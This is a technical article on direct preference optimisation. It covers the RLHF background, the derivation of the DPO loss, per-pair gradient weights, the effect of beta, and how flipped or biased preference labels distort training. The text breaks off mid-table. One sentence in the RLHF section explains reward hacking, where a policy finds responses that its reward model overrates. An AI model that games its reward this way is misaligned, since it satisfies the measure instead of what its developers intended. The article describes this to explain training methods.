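# Direct preference optimisation (DPO): failure modes, memory cost and variants that reweight preference pairs

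## Background: training language models on preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was then the usual way to train on such judgements. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but it does need good pairs. Much of the later research concerns what goes wrong when the pairs are mislabelled or poor, and whether giving some pairs more weight than others is worth the extra memory.

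### From next-token prediction to preferences

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of text and produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a base model continues the user's text rather than answering it. It may follow a question with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of questions.

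The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to give those responses a high probability. The model then answers instructions, but it does so by imitating whatever is in the data. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful model should have learned that the misconception exists, but should not repeat it in half of its answers. Demonstrations are also harder to collect than comparisons, because many people who could not write a good summary of a court ruling can tell which of two summaries is better.

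A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The label records only which response was preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a comparison of two responses may hide the intensity of the preference. For example, the label is the same whether the chosen response is slightly better worded or the rejected response contains dangerous medical advice.

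### The reward-model route

RLHF turns pairs into a better model in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer, which maps a prompt and a response to a single number r(x, y). The labels contain no such numbers, so training needs a rule that links rewards to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

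P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose one response has a reward of 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the first response should win about 82 comparisons in 100. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change this probability, because the formula uses only their difference. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded label. In this example, the loss is 0.20 if the label marks the first response as preferred and 1.70 if it marks the second.

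Under this model, a label that favours the lower-reward response is not necessarily a mistake. In the example, 18 labels in 100 should favour it even if every labeller is careful. The model also makes the strong assumption that all labellers share one scale of quality. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this assumption can tilt training towards the majority's taste and away from minority views.

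The second step is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, now called the policy and written π_θ, generates responses to a set of prompts; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the parameters θ so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model from which the policy starts. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. If β is 0.1 and the policy makes a response twenty times as likely as the reference model does, that response loses 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, from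 its reward.

The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the policy will find responses that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. With the penalty, the method worked well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that people preferred the outputs of InstructGPT, OpenAI's RLHF-trained model of 2022, to those of much larger base models given suitable prompts.

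RLHF with PPO also required a lot of memory and compute, and was hard to get working reliably. Standard PPO uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. The policy must also generate new text throughout training. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most supposedly aligned open models had only been through SFT. DPO pursues the same objective with a single loss on the preference pairs, and needs only the policy and the reference model. Lambert says it took people until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work, after which its use spread quickly.

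Many groups reduce memory use further with LoRA adapters. LoRA freezes a model's large weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two thin, trainable matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 32 (the width of the thin matrices) has 262,144 trainable numbers, about 1.6% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

### Datasets

Two datasets of preference pairs recur throughout the literature on DPO, and the original DPO paper used both in its experiments. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH) holds about 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant, each ending in two model-written responses and a label for the one a human preferred. The TL;DR dataset consists of Reddit posts with short summaries, to which researchers at OpenAI added human comparisons between pairs of summaries.

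In UltraFeedback, a dataset Ganqu Cui and colleagues released in 2023, GPT-4 rather than human annotators scored four responses to each of roughly 64,000 prompts. Users of the dataset turn the scores into preference pairs, commonly by pairing the highest-scored response with one of the others. Lambert regards UltraFeedback as the first prominent open dataset of synthetic preferences and credits it with helping to start the DPO era.

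Developers now build much larger sets in a similar way. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) built one for the Swiss open Apertus models by generating responses with 24 models of 0.5 to 675 billion parameters. A judge model rated each response from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the highest average score became the chosen one and the response with the lowest became the rejected one, which gave 245,898 pairs. This makes the score gap within each pair as wide as possible, which lowers the risk that a small error by the judge reverses the order, but it does not protect against a bias that affects all the judge's scores.

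### Measures

Most results on DPO are win rates, meaning the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's response to an opponent's, with a tie usually counting as half a win. For example, *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO and rank-32 LoRA adapters on 89 pairs in 4.5 minutes of GPU time. The trained model won 18 blind comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4, a win rate of 20/24, or 83%. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 71% to 94%.

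The judge is nearly always another language model, because human judges are slow and expensive. Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4 in this role by asking people to compare the same summaries. In comparisons of DPO with PPO, GPT-4 agreed with the human judges 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, and the humans agreed with one another 65% of the time. People preferred the DPO summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better and 54% when also asked which was more concise, so the extra instruction changed the winner. Rafailov and colleagues added it because, under the simpler instructions, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

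Length-controlled win rates are meant to correct for this bias. The best known comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and, by default, the judge. A regression estimates how much differences in length affect the verdicts, then predicts the win rate for responses of equal length. The correction can raise or lower a score. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), Mistral 7B Instruct has a raw win rate of 5.47% against GPT-4o and a length-controlled one of 6.77%. Win rates from different experimental setups should not be compared. The same paper lists an earlier team's win rates beside its own but warns against comparing them, because that team used a different opponent, judge and starting model.

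Arena-Hard, the other common benchmark, works the same way but with harder prompts. Its first version has 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models. A judge model compares each response with a fixed baseline model's response.

Preference accuracy is easier to measure because it requires no new text. It is the share of held-out pairs on which the model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one, so random guessing scores 50%. A reward model ranks responses by r, while a policy trained with DPO ranks them by its implicit reward, which is β times the log of the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. High accuracy shows that the policy can rank responses written by other models, but it doesn't show that the policy writes good ones. Mislabelled held-out pairs also lower the score of a model that ranks them correctly.

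### Where DPO stands in 2025 and 2026

Open-model developers still use DPO widely, most often as a middle stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) trained the Allen Institute for AI's fully open models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, and reported gains at each stage. *Jais 2* (2026) applied DPO to Arabic-centred models after instruction tuning, with more than 200,000 pairs that a model had judged. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) combined DPO with a second loss in the first step after SFT, before several rounds of reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), from Thomson Reuters, dropped the separate SFT stage after finding that it quickly eroded general ability. It used two stages of DPO instead, as a warm start for reinforcement learning that needed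 little compute.

Other developers run DPO last, in an online form where the current policy generates new responses, a judge or reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs immediately. Mistral did this for the reasoning models in *Ministral 3* (2026), after SFT and reinforcement learning, and found that online DPO matched human preferences clearly better than offline DPO. Any response stuck in an endless loop automatically lost its comparison. Xu and colleagues also ran DPO after reinforcement learning. Online DPO alone made their 70-billion-parameter model's responses short and brittle, so they trained it on the fixed pairs first. Over the two DPO stages, its average on their development benchmarks rose from 55.3% to 61.2%, and the share of degenerate outputs fell from 10.6% to 3.3%.

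Several recent teams chose methods other than DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026) instead used reinforcement learning against a reward model, so that the policy would learn from its own responses rather than from a fixed dataset. *Bathys* (2026), which describes a search agent, compared DPO with KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad, and kept KTO because it was stronger and more stable. The two methods used the data in different forms, however, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning and then distilled them into one. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks that DPO still produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories now have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models.

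## The DPO loss and the weight it gives each pair

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues wrote a formula for the policy that maximises this objective and used it to remove the reward from the problem.

### From the objective to the loss

The derivation treats each prompt separately. It assumes that β is above zero and that the reference model gives every response some probability, however small. At first it also lets the policy be any probability distribution over responses, whether or not a neural network could represent it. For a prompt x, the quantity to maximise is the average, over the policy's own responses y, of

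r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise, the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β. The reward term can move inside the logarithm, which gives the average of

log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The lower part of this fraction is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one over all responses. Let Z(x) be its sum. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

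π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, only the KL divergence needs to be minimised. Its minimum is zero, reached only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of the reward divided by β. If one response has a reward 0.5 higher than another and β is 0.1, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. With β at 0.5, the factor is about 2.7.

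This formula was known before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second, β log Z(x), is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. This step assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes how people choose and that both responses answer the same prompt. Responses to different prompts would have different values of Z, so the terms would not cancel.

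Finally, the trainable policy π_θ takes the place of the unknown π*, and training looks for the θ that makes the recorded labels most probable. The reward margin is

u = β log [π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]

The policy's implicit rewards give the recorded label a probability of p = σ(u), so the loss for one pair is −log σ(u). DPO minimises the average loss over the dataset. RLHF trains its reward model with the same loss, but uses the reward model's output where DPO uses implicit rewards.

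Writing the reward in this form does not rule out any set of preferences. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, and Rafailov and colleagues proved that every family of rewards that differ only by such an amount contains exactly one that the implicit reward can express. The term that depends only on the prompt also cancels for rankings of three or more responses.

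The last step also assumes that the network can come close to π* and that the dataset has enough pairs and covers the responses that matter. Ideally, the reference model generated the responses in the dataset. The responses in the HH dataset came from an unknown model, so Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used the result as the reference, to bring it closer to the source of the data.

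### What a training step computes

For each pair, a training step needs four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under each of the two models. The responses already exist, so a model can process all the tokens of a response in one pass. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, excluding those of the prompt.

Here is an example with β = 0.1. Log-probabilities are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm.

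| Response | Reference model | Policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −50 | −48 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −42 | −45 | −3 | −0.3 |

The chosen response is now about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin u is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5, p is 0.622 and the loss is 0.474. The program then computes the gradient through the policy alone. Because the reference model never changes, the program can also compute its log-probabilities in a single pass over the dataset before training, which saves memory.

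Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, lists the metrics recorded during training, which include the log-probabilities, the implicit rewards, the average margin and the share of pairs with a positive margin. The trained model and the reference model are normally identical at the start, so every margin begins at zero and the loss begins at log 2, or about 0.693.

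In the example, the margin is positive although the policy still makes the rejected response about 20 (e³) times as likely as the chosen one. This is because the margin measures only the change from the reference model, which favoured the rejected response by 8 nats. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods match only if the reference model never favours a rejected response by more than the true difference in reward divided by β. But their own formula shows that when it does, the best RLHF policy also favours the rejected response. With enough labels from the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's loss is lowest at that same policy. The equivalence therefore still holds, but the objective that both methods share can leave a poor reference model's ranking in place.

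### The gradient and its built-in weight

The gradient shows how much each pair moves the policy. The derivative of σ(u) is σ(u) · σ(−u), so the derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). The reference model's terms in u do not depend on θ and drop out. What is left is

gradient = −β · σ(−u) · [∇ log π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y⁻|x)]

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ. Training steps go against the gradient, so they follow the bracket, which points towards a more likely chosen response and a less likely rejected one. The factor σ(−u) equals 1 − p, the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the opposite label. It acts as a weight between 0 and 1 on each pair. As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) sets out in a short derivation, every pair starts with a weight of σ(0) = 1/2, and the weight falls steadily as the margin grows. If the policy ranks a pair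 wrongly, u is negative and the weight is above 1/2. A developer who also multiplies the pair's loss by a pair weight w changes the total to w · σ(−u).

Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight σ(−u) from DPO could cause the language model to degenerate. This is probably because a log-probability has no lower limit, so an unweighted loss can always fall further by making the rejected response even less likely. In DPO, the weight reduces this effect once the margin is large.

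The pair in the example has a weight of σ(−0.5) = 0.378. Suppose now that its label is flipped, so that the worse response counts as chosen. The two models' probabilities are the same as before, but the margin becomes −0.5, the loss rises to 0.974 and the weight to 0.622. The direction of the update also reverses. The flipped label has 1.65 times the weight of the correct one, and the general rule is simple:

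σ(u) / σ(−u) = e^u

Here u is the margin under the correct label.

| Margin u | Loss, correct label | Weight, correct label | Weight, flipped label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 20 |

At the start of training, mislabelled and correctly labelled pairs have the same weight. Once the policy has learned from other pairs to rank a certain kind of response correctly, a mislabelled pair of that kind has nearly the maximum weight, while correctly labelled pairs of that kind have almost none. A high weight is sometimes useful, because the policy should learn from a correctly labelled pair that it still ranks wrongly. But σ(−u) depends only on the margin, so two pairs with the same margin get the same weight even if one is mislabelled.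 The effect of flipped labels on the final policy depends on how common they are.

### How the weight builds up over training

The weight σ(−u) approaches zero but never reaches it, so a correctly labelled pair keeps increasing its own margin. For large u the weight is roughly e^(−u), and a margin that grows at a rate proportional to e^(−u) increases with the logarithm of time. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, derived this result for a single pair and then measured margins in full training runs. In their main run, on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with LoRA adapters, the log of the ratio between the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps. In six other models it reached between 204 and 629. Their optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients, so they claim only that the margin grows without limit,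 not that the theory gives its exact speed.

Real pairs also share one set of parameters, so an update for one pair changes the margins of others. Xu and colleagues showed that easy pairs, which have large margins, contribute almost nothing to the gradient and that hard pairs dominate it. If the two groups' gradients conflict, the easy pairs' margins can shrink.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much of the total weight falls on a few pairs. They summed each pair's σ(−u) over training, then calculated the heaviest tenth's share of the total. If all pairs counted equally, that share would be 10%. Each run used 1,000 pairs, from HH for the two small GPT-2 models and from UltraFeedback for the larger ones.

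| Model | Epoch 1 | Later | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) | 10.9% | 28.8% (epoch 100) | 39.6% (epoch 1,000) |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 11.0% | 32.3% (epoch 100) | 43.7% (epoch 1,000) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% | 39.9% (epoch 2) | 43.8% (epoch 3) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% (epoch 2) | 52.5% (epoch 3) |

The results for the larger models matter more in practice, because many developers train for two or three epochs and few would train for 1,000. By the end of the third epoch, a tenth of the pairs accounted for about half of the accumulated weight in Llama-3-8B. In the first epoch, the weight was spread nearly evenly across the pairs in all four models, so it should be much less concentrated for a developer who stops after one epoch.

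Sasaki and Sato also explain why each pair's accumulated weight is worth tracking. If the margins respond roughly linearly to changes in the parameters, the total parameter change is a sum of one fixed direction per pair, each multiplied by that pair's accumulated weight. If the policy can also rank all the pairs correctly at once, long training moves towards the solution that maximises the smallest margin, as in a support vector machine. Only the pairs at that smallest margin, called support pairs, then determine the direction of the update. In runs on 100 HH pairs, the theoretical upper bound on the number of support pairs was 14 for GPT-2 Small and 11 for GPT-2 Medium. These bounds hold for the linear approximation, which may fail during the training of large models.

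The easy pairs in the GPT-2 Medium run lost their weight as the gap between the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses widened from 12 nats at epoch 1 to 129 at epoch 1,000. Both averages fell, from −247 to −308 for chosen responses and from −259 to −437 for rejected ones, so the gap widened only because the rejected average fell faster.

The study found a second kind of sparsity in the bracketed part of the gradient. More than 90% of its entries were close to zero in all five models tested, compared with 4% to 20% for the SFT gradient. This happens because the chosen and rejected responses often share many tokens, especially near the beginning, and the contributions of those tokens cancel.

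These measurements do not show whether the pairs with the most weight were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, since all three kinds keep a small or negative margin for a long time and so accumulate weight. Because the weight is concentrated, the quality of a small part of the dataset can matter far more than its size suggests, particularly after the first epoch.

### What β does

According to Hugging Face's documentation, "Higher β means less deviation from the reference model". The size of the deviation follows from the closed-form policy. For two responses whose rewards differ by 1.5, the best policy shifts the log-ratio between them by 1.5/β, which is 15 nats at β = 0.1 and 3 nats at β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their experiments and 0.5 for TL;DR summaries, and 0.1 is still Hugging Face's default.

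In the gradient, β appears twice. Inside σ(−u) it determines how soon a pair's weight fades: the weight drops to 0.047 after a shift of 30 nats at β = 0.1, but after only 6 nats at β = 0.5. It also multiplies the whole gradient, so a smaller β means smaller steps unless the learning rate goes up to compensate. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, showed that these two effects work against each other. If training effectively stops once the factor β · σ(−u) falls below some small tolerance τ, the log-ratio shift at that point is

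log(β/τ − 1) / β

For β below 2τ, the gradient is too weak from the start, so the policy hardly moves. The policy moves furthest from the reference model when β is about 4.6τ, and less far above that. Kruzhilov tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, but the policy barely moved at the smallest values of β. The estimated peak was near β = 0.003, far below the usual 0.1, so the standard advice that lowering β lets the policy move further holds at ordinary settings. AdamW, the optimiser most developers use, rescales gradients and hides much of the effect until β is very small. All of Kruzhilov's experiments used LoRA on models of at most 4 billion parameters.

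This double role may explain why descriptions of β conflict. *SP^2DPO* (2026), for example, says smaller values give softer updates and keep the policy closer to the reference model, the reverse of the usual account. That fairly describes the first steps of plain gradient descent, where the gradient is proportional to β, but the policy that minimises the loss is further from the reference model when β is smaller.

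Developers can't tell from the loss alone which of two runs with different β is better, because the loss depends on β and the log-ratio shift only through their product, u. A small shift with a large β can give the same loss as a large shift with a small β. Kruzhilov trained two models on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 percentage points. Dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant makes the curves easier to compare without changing which policy is best. Developers who keep the standard loss should choose β by win rate and KL divergence.

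## How wrong labels and poor responses distort the result

A preference pair can mislead DPO because its label is wrong or because both its responses are poor. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) calls wrong labels pairwise noise and poor responses pointwise noise. Wrong labels can come from random slips, systematic bias or pairs with no right answer, and each affects DPO differently.

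| Problem | Example | What DPO would learn from unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | An annotator sometimes clicks the wrong button | The right preference, but too weakly |
| Flips that depend on content | A judge favours the longer response even when it is worse | Possibly the opposite preference |
| Near-ties | Two summaries are equally good, but the label must name one | Correctly, no preference |
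| Poor responses | Both answers are wrong, and the label marks the less harmful one | The right order of two bad answers |

Real datasets are finite, which makes random flips and near-ties more harmful than the table suggests.

### How common wrong labels are

A common estimate is that 20% to 40% of the labels in preference data are wrong. It comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which gathered noise rates from six earlier papers. Crowd workers had rates of 19% to 37% on MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. Language models used as judges had rates of 15% to about 42% across five datasets, including 22% on TL;DR and 28% to 31% on HH. Reward models had rates of 21% to 37% across four datasets. *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (Liang, Chen and colleagues,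 2024) cites the same paper for a narrower range of 20% to 30%.

These figures measure disagreement with another label that is treated as correct. If a person chose that label, it may also be wrong. In the test by Rafailov and colleagues, people agreed with one another on only 65% of summary comparisons.

Liang and colleagues also estimated the noise rate themselves, using human labels for 200 TL;DR pairs and labels from two language models for 1,000. Agreement between labellers ranged from 57% to 76%, from which they inferred a noise rate of roughly 25% to 45%. That is probably too high. If two labellers make independent mistakes at a rate ε, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Disagreement on 24% to 43% of pairs then implies an error rate of 14% to 31%. Shared biases would make the true error rate higher than this calculation suggests,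 since two labellers who both favour long responses will agree on the same mistakes.

Some disagreement involves no mistake. Gao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model to define the true order of responses in their experiments. They produced some of their noisy labels with the Bradley-Terry model, dividing the difference in reward by an adjustable temperature. At a temperature of 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model that DPO assumes. Interpolating between their settings suggests that labels produced at this temperature would contradict the reward model's order on about 21% of TL;DR pairs and 29% of pairs from the helpfulness part of HH. These percentages depend on how well the reward model's scores fit the Bradley-Terry scale, but both fall within the 20% to 40% range that researchers usually call noise. That range is therefore a fair estimate of how often labels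 conflict, but the share of outright mistakes is probably lower.

Wu and colleagues offer indirect evidence that HH contains some wrong labels. Their noise-resistant loss, Dr. DPO, reached a preference accuracy of 66.2% on the original dataset, compared with 63.6% for DPO, and they attribute the gain to labels that were already wrong. A different loss can also help for reasons unrelated to noise, so this is only suggestive.

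### How flips shift the optimum

Let η be the probability that a careful labeller prefers the better of two responses. If labels then flip at random at a rate ε, the recorded label favours the better response with probability

q = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η)

The first term covers votes for the better response that stay as they are, and the second covers votes for the worse response that flip. DPO fits the probability p = σ(u) to the labels it receives, so it learns q instead of η. Liang and colleagues proved that flips move DPO's optimum in this way. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, write out the best margin for a single pair:

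clean labels: u = log [η / (1 − η)]
noisy labels: u = log [q / (1 − q)]

With η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, q is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and the best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. At β = 0.1, the policy should shift the log-ratio between the two responses by 22 nats, but the noisy labels reduce the shift to 10.5 nats.

The weights from the previous section determine where the margin u settles. Suppose the policy treats a large group of similar pairs alike. Each correct label raises the margin with weight σ(−u), and each flipped label lowers it with weight σ(u). At a margin of 1.05, these weights are 0.26 and 0.74. If 74 of every 100 labels are correct and 26 are flipped, the two effects then cancel and the margin stops moving.

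Rearranging the formula for q shows that random flips cannot reverse a preference while ε is below one half:

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½)

If ε is below 0.5 and η is above 0.5, q is also above 0.5. At ε = 0.5, the labels contain no information and the best margin is zero, so the policy stays at the reference model. If ε is above 0.5, the policy learns the opposite preference.

| Clean probability η | Best margin, no flips | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
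|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Label noise shrinks strong preferences the most. At a flip rate of 0.2, q cannot exceed 0.8, so no margin can exceed log 4, or about 1.39. A preference that 99% of careful labellers share therefore ends up only slightly stronger than one that 90% share. This matters when some pairs contrast a safe answer with a dangerous one and others differ mainly in style, because noise removes most of the difference in strength between them.

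Flips that depend on content can do worse. Qu and colleagues allow the two directions to have different rates, which may also vary from pair to pair:

q = (1 − ε₀)η + ε₁(1 − η)

Here ε₀ is the rate at which votes for the better response flip, and ε₁ is the rate for votes for the worse one. Suppose the shorter response in each pair is slightly better, with η = 0.6, and the judge's bias towards length flips 30% of the votes for it (ε₀ = 0.3) and none of the others (ε₁ = 0). Then q is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Only 18% of the labels have changed, but the majority now favours the longer response and the best margin is negative. Collecting more labels from the same judge would only make the policy more likely to favour the worse response.

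Random flips have little effect on near-ties. If η is one half, q is also one half at any flip rate, so with enough labels the margin stays at zero.

### Why finite data makes errors worse

Learning q for a pair would take many labels, but most datasets have only one per pair. With a single label, no finite margin minimises the loss, so if the label is wrong, training can keep lowering the loss by making the worse response more and more likely relative to the better one. If ten people had labelled the pair and seven had chosen the better response, the loss would be lowest at a margin of log(7/3), or about 0.85.

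Correctly labelled similar pairs partly offset a wrong label, because a policy that has learned from them will initially rank the mislabelled pair correctly. But the mislabelled pair then keeps its high weight until the policy fits the wrong label. A large model can fit individual pairs, so it can memorise the error with enough passes over the data.

When two responses are nearly tied, a single label still favours one of them, so training enlarges a difference that is small or absent. For this reason, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) count such ambiguous pairs as a source of noise in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, and adjust the margin that each pair is meant to reach.

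Liang and colleagues' results by epoch fit this explanation. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on TL;DR for up to three epochs, after flipping none, 20% or 40% of the labels, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's chosen ones. When they had flipped labels, the second and third epochs generally gave worse results than the first. With 20% flipped, Mistral's win rate under DPO fell from 56.8% after the first epoch to 48.6% after the third, and Llama's fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. With none flipped, Llama's win rate rose from 49.0% to 53.6% in the second epoch, so longer training was not harmful in itself.

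They also compared DPO's losses on flipped and unflipped pairs in the Llama model. The two distributions were similar, and the gap between them narrowed as training went on, as we would expect if the policy were also fitting the wrong labels. However, they used the model from the end of the first epoch as the reference for the second measurement, so that measurement covers only what the second epoch added. These results favour stopping after one epoch when the labels are in doubt, or at least checking win rates before starting another.

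### How much performance noise costs

The main controlled experiments on noise rates date from 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced, but they still give the clearest measurements of DPO's sensitivity to flipped labels.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, on TL;DR and on the helpfulness part of HH. For each prompt, the fine-tuned model generated eight responses, which they grouped at random into four pairs. Their 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels, and they switched 5% to 50% of these to the wrong label. After training with DPO at β = 0.5, they counted how often the reward model scored the new model's response higher than the starting model's. They repeated each experiment five to ten times with different random seeds.

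Wrong labels were produced in three ways. The first method flipped each pair's label with the same probability. The second drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model at various temperatures, and the third added random errors to the rewards before comparing them. The second and third methods made errors more common when the two responses were close in quality.

Adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%, and by less than 10 points when it was below 30%. The most quoted result, a 30-point drop, is therefore the upper end of the range and applies only at very high noise rates. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise, and fell below half only when the labels were completely random.

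The factor 1 − 2ε suggests why the damage accelerates as noise rises. For weak preferences, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)². A developer would need about 3 times as many labels at 20% noise as with clean labels, 6 times as many at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%. A dataset with spare labels can therefore still be large enough at low noise rates but too small at higher ones.

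At the same noise rate, all three kinds of error did similar harm. Gao and colleagues conclude that only the rate matters, but they did not test systematic bias. In all three cases, the better response in every pair was still more likely than not to be labelled as chosen, until the labels became completely random. A judge that favours longer responses breaks that condition. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the later, published version of Liang and colleagues' work, added four noise settings meant to resemble practice. Its method, which reduces the influence of uncertain pairs, outperformed the alternatives in all four.

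Wu and colleagues found a similar acceleration on HH. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO after flipping a share of the labels at random, then measured preference accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | 63.6% | 62.3% | 61.3% | 58.5% | 55.2% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and flipping 40% lowered it by a further 6.1 points. With GPT-4 as judge, the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses fell from 54.4% with no added flips to 49.0% with 40% of labels flipped.

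Liang and colleagues' first set of experiments showed a different pattern. GPT-4 compared the models' responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, for UltraFeedback and for Alpaca Comparison, a set of instructions with model-written answers. For TL;DR, it compared them with the chosen summaries.

| DPO win rate | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
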